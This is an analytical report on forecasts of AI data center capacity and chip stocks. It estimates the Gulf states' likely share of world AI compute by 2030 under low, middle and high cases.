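Forecasts of data center power demand have a poor record, though. The research firm BloombergNEF expects US data centers to need 194 GW in 2035 (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). It forecast 106 GW seven months earlier and about 78 GW in April 2025. BloombergNEF raised its estimate for one country by a factor of 2.5 in 15 months, so it can't be very sure of the world total either.

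### The chips behind the gigawatts

World compute grows faster in H100 equivalents (H100e) than in gigawatts, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The world's stock tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

Epoch AI also finds that the quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. This is the growth rate of sales, not of the stock. But if sales kept growing that fast, the stock would soon grow at nearly the same rate, because most of the chips in it would be recent. If sales leveled off, the stock would keep growing, but much more slowly. Suppose the stock grows 2.5 times in 2026, to 50 million H100e. By the end of 2030 it would be:

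if the stock keeps growing 2.5 times a year: 20 million × 2.5⁵ ≈ 2 billion H100e

if yearly sales stay at the 2026 level: 50 million + 4 × 30 million = 170 million H100e

The first total is more than eleven times the second. If the average chip is as efficient as those Epoch AI expects in the later Stargate UAE buildings, the 300 GW forecast equals roughly 500 million H100 equivalents, which is between the two totals.

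So far, forecasts of faster growth in world compute have been more accurate. Dean expected 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, slightly below Epoch AI's later count, and 40 million at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's data imply that the world had passed 40 million by July 2026.

The Gulf's chip ceilings look small next to this growth. The reported UAE maximum of 500,000 GB300s a year is about 1.3 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's supplier Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. At that rate, Broadcom ships the equivalent of the UAE's yearly maximum in about eight weeks.

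Stargate UAE shows what growth does to the share of a single site. At full size Epoch AI expects it to have 2.02 million H100e, which is a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025. But it will not be finished for years. If the stock keeps growing 2.5 times a year, the site's share when it opens will be:

opening in January 2028: 2.02 ÷ (20 × 2.5²) ≈ 1.6 percent

opening in January 2029: 2.02 ÷ (20 × 2.5³) ≈ 0.6 percent

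A one-year delay would cut Abu Dhabi's share of world compute by more than half, though newer chips in the later buildings would offset some of the loss. If world compute only doubled each year, the share would be 2.5 percent on schedule and 1.3 percent with the delay.

Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power grew 2.6 times. The capacity measure also counts memory and the connections between chips. A region that installs mostly new chips could therefore have a larger share of this capacity than of computing power measured in H100 equivalents.

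### What the announced sites would add up to

Europe 2031 puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute in 2031 at a little under 70 percent, China's at about 15 percent, Europe's at about 5 percent and the rest of the world's at about 11 percent. It gives no separate figure for the Gulf, but it lists the gigawatt-scale plans behind its estimate for the rest of the world.

| Country | Announced gigawatt-scale sites | Share of the list |
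|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5.0 GW | 21 percent |
| India | 5.0 GW | 21 percent |
| South Korea | 4.0 GW | 17 percent |
| Canada | 3.6 GW | 15 percent |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW | 15 percent |
| Brazil | 2.5 GW | 11 percent |
| Total | 23.6 GW | 100 percent |

The UAE and Saudi Arabia together have 8.5 GW. There are several ways to turn this into a share:

of Europe 2031's world total for 2031: 8.5 ÷ 370 = 2.3 percent

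of the AI Futures Project's newer total for 2030: 8.5 ÷ 300 = 2.8 percent

of Bain's total for 2030: 8.5 ÷ 200 = 4.3 percent

by dividing the 11 percent in proportion to the list: 8.5 ÷ 24 × 11 percent = 3.9 percent

The last method gives too high a figure for the Gulf. Eleven percent of 370 GW is about 41 GW, but the listed sites total only 24 GW. The authors expect smaller projects in countries such as Australia, Malaysia and Japan to help fill the gap. Dividing the whole 41 GW in proportion to the list gives the Gulf more than 14 GW, about 6 GW more than its listed sites total.

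The 8.5 GW is also doubtful. It assumes that the UAE finishes its whole 5 GW campus, most of which has no announced users. The other 3.5 GW comes from three Saudi entries: Humain's joint venture with AMD and Cisco, its preliminary agreement with the Saudi Telecom Company, and the Oxagon campus. That is nearly twice Humain's 2030 target of 1.9 GW, so the entries may overlap or be meant for later years.

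Two technical adjustments could raise the Gulf's projected share. First, if the 8.5 GW is power for computers alone, the sites would need about 11.9 GW including cooling, or 3.2 percent of 370 GW. Second, Europe 2031 measures China's share in gigawatts, although Chinese chips do much less computing per watt. China has about 11.5 percent of the world's AI compute in gigawatts but only 5 percent in H100e. If that efficiency gap lasted until 2031, counting in H100e would raise every other region's share by about a tenth.

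Counting planned sites as if all of them will be finished can distort a forecast considerably, as the data behind the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* show. In mid-2025, countries other than the United States, China and the EU members had about 12 percent of the known computing capacity outside China. If companies completed every plan in the data, that share would rise to 43 percent by 2030. About two thirds of the planned total for these countries first appears in 2030, partly because the staff assigned some undated projects to that year.

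The AI Futures Project has projected much smaller shares for the rest of the world, though its estimates vary. *Why America Wins* projects that countries other than the United States and China will keep about 10 percent of advanced AI chips through 2027. Dean, who counts by owner, projects that the share held by companies outside the United States and China's four largest technology companies will fall from 9 to 5 percent over the same years, as American giants outbid them. In the newer forecast described in the draft of Europe 2031, countries other than the United States and China have no share by the end of the decade.

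That last result is too extreme. Customs records suggest that other countries, including those in Europe, still received about 12 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026. But the downward trend supports the skeptics' main point. Europe 2031 projects a 16 percent share for these countries in 2031, which would require their share to rise again after several years of decline.

### Published forecasts for the Gulf

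Articles about the region most often cite a forecast of 3.3 GW of data center capacity by 2030. MENA Startup Digest's *Gulf's Data Center Capacity Set to Triple* reports that Middle Eastern capacity will grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW within five years. It credits the business news site AGBI but names no forecaster and describes no method, so readers cannot check the assumptions.

The 3.3 GW figure covers all data centers, including those for file storage and websites, and the whole Middle East rather than just the six Gulf states. Even if all 3.3 GW were in the Gulf and held AI chips, the region would have 0.9 percent of Europe 2031's world total. Counting only the 2.3 GW of growth gives 0.6 percent. A fairer comparison is with all the world's data centers. Communicate reports a consultancy's forecast of 198 GW for these in 2030, which would give the Middle East 1.7 percent, up from 1.2 percent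 in 2025.

The 3.3 GW forecast is hard to reconcile with the region's plans. According to the same article, Humain will add 1.9 GW by 2030, which leaves only 0.4 GW of growth for everyone else, less than half the capacity of Stargate UAE. Either the unknown forecaster expected many projects to fail, or the forecast predates the largest announcements.

Analysys Mason, a consulting firm, expects the Gulf's share of AI capacity to reflect its share of the world economy. It gives no percentage, but the six states produce about 2 percent of the world's GDP, which would correspond to 2 GW of the firm's 100 GW world total. The firm counts more than $30 billion of announced investment in Gulf AI data centers through 2030. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, including chips, that would not pay for one gigawatt. At $12 billion per gigawatt for only land, buildings and utilities, it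 would cover 2.5 GW. The forecast is therefore plausible if tenants bring their own chips. Its weak point is the world total, since 2 GW would be only 0.7 percent if that total were 300 GW.

The Middle East Institute gives a much higher estimate, saying the Gulf could account for 5 to 10 percent of the world's new GPU capacity for AI, thanks to cheap energy, state capital and the chip deals with Washington. If the world adds 270 GW between 2026 and 2030, that share would be 13.5 to 27 GW. Even the low end is well above the 8.5 GW that Europe 2031 lists for the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The forecast is more plausible if the world adds only 70 GW, since the Gulf would then need 3.5 to 7 GW.

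The region is not yet close to that pace. The world is adding at least 30 million H100e in 2026. If Khazna's three new buildings were already full of GB300s, the buildings and Humain's cluster would together have 394,000 H100e, or about 1.3 percent of the year's additions.

Strategy&, a consulting firm owned by PwC, estimates how much compute the Gulf will need rather than how much it will host. It forecast the number of tokens AI models would process for Gulf users, then converted that into computing operations and finally into chips, arriving at 400,000 to 500,000 GPUs by 2028. If these were all GB300s, they would need 0.8 to 1 GW, about as much as Stargate UAE alone. Gulf demand will probably keep growing after 2028, but the region's larger plans still depend on foreign customers.

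### What a large share would take

If the world has 300 GW of AI data center capacity in 2030, a 10 percent share for the Gulf would be 30 GW. Running that much all year would take 263 TWh of electricity, a third of what the Gulf countries generated in 2023. They would also have to build almost three times the capacity they have announced. Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that the Gulf can build at the scale the world will need, and cite analysts who consider its grids too unreliable for data centers that need constant power. On-site turbines and batteries can make up for unreliable grids at a few sites, but not for 30 GW of data centers.

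Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare AI compute to oil and argue that a country could cause real damage with even a single-digit percentage of world supply if it could credibly take that share offline. The effect on a single company could be larger. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, a completed Stargate UAE would add about a tenth to OpenAI's total while holding less than 2 percent of the world's compute.

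### Low, middle and high cases

The three cases below estimate the Gulf's capacity at the end of 2030 and compare it with a world total of 200 to 300 GW. They start with IT power and add 40 percent for cooling and other overhead, because the world totals seem to include this overhead.

In the low case, the Gulf has 1 GW of IT power. The UAE doubles what Khazna has just built, to 0.6 GW, and then stops building. Saudi Arabia reaches 0.3 GW and the other states together reach 0.1 GW. This would take both bad luck and caution, such as another round of attacks and a main tenant that never commits.

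The middle case is 2.5 GW. It assumes that the UAE completes Stargate and adds another 0.5 GW, Saudi Arabia reaches 0.7 GW, and Qatar and the smaller states have 0.3 GW. Even this is ambitious, because the region would have to add 0.55 GW a year from 2027 to 2030, more than three times as fast as Khazna, which took about two years to build 0.3 GW. But builders can work on many buildings at once, and Khazna is already preparing the next phase of Stargate UAE.

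The high case of 8 GW includes everything the UAE has announced, Humain's full target for 2030 and all of Qatar's permitted chips. The Gulf would have to add almost 2 GW a year to reach it. The chip ceilings might allow this. At its reported maximum, the UAE could import 2 million chips from 2027 to 2030. They would need about 4 GW if they were GB300s, and more than 6 GW if each drew as much power as the Vera Rubin chips in Humain's latest plan. However, the UAE's quota may end in 2027, and Humain would need far larger licenses than it has received.

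Funding would probably be Saudi Arabia's first constraint. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, told the Financial Times that building 6.6 GW by 2034 would cost about $77 billion, according to EnterpriseAM. That is about $12 billion per gigawatt, roughly the cost of the land, buildings and utilities without chips. Fortune's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026) reports that state money is limited, so Humain may need tenants who can buy the chips themselves.

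The world total and the Gulf total will probably rise and fall together. If AI spending keeps growing quickly, American companies will need more sites, and some will consider building in the Gulf. If spending collapses, they may cancel foreign projects first. The highest shares in the table combine a high Gulf total with a low world total, so they are less likely than they would be if the two totals were independent.

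Sovereign funds let Gulf developers finance projects before they have signed tenants, which private developers elsewhere usually can't do, according to Marmore MENA, a research firm that covers the region. The Gulf could therefore keep building through a slump and gain share of world compute. But the funds can't supply chips or protect cables. Marmore MENA calls both chip access and connectivity "conditional and revocable", and points out that the cable routes through the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz were both compromised at the same time in 2026.

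Several events in 2027 should show which case is most likely, including BIS's April decision on G42, the start of construction in Qatar and how many of the remaining Stargate buildings Khazna begins at the same time. A signed OpenAI lease would be better evidence than any of these, because it would commit a customer to paying for the computers.

All three cases count compute by location, and Gulf companies would own less than the region hosts. In the middle case, if G42 owned a fifth of the UAE's chips, Qai a third of Qatar's and Humain all of Saudi Arabia's, the three companies would together own at most 1.1 GW of the Gulf's 2.5 GW, or 0.5 to 0.8 percent of the world total.

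| Case for the end of 2030 | IT power in the Gulf | Total power | Share of a 200–300 GW world | Main assumptions | Events that would lead there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 GW | 1.4 GW | 0.5–0.7 percent | Stargate UAE stops at about half size; Humain builds a sixth of its target | Renewed attacks on data centers; G42 loses its approval; OpenAI does not sign; Washington taxes American data centers abroad |
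| Middle | 2.5 GW | 3.5 GW | 1.2–1.8 percent | Stargate UAE reaches 1 GW by 2029; Humain builds over a third of its target | A lasting truce; G42 keeps its approval; OpenAI signs; Humain gets larger licenses and finds investors |
| High | 8 GW | 11.2 GW | 3.7–5.6 percent | The UAE, Humain and Qatar complete all their announced or permitted capacity | Other American companies sign for several gigawatts in the UAE; local opposition blocks many US sites; Washington raises or drops its chip ceilings |
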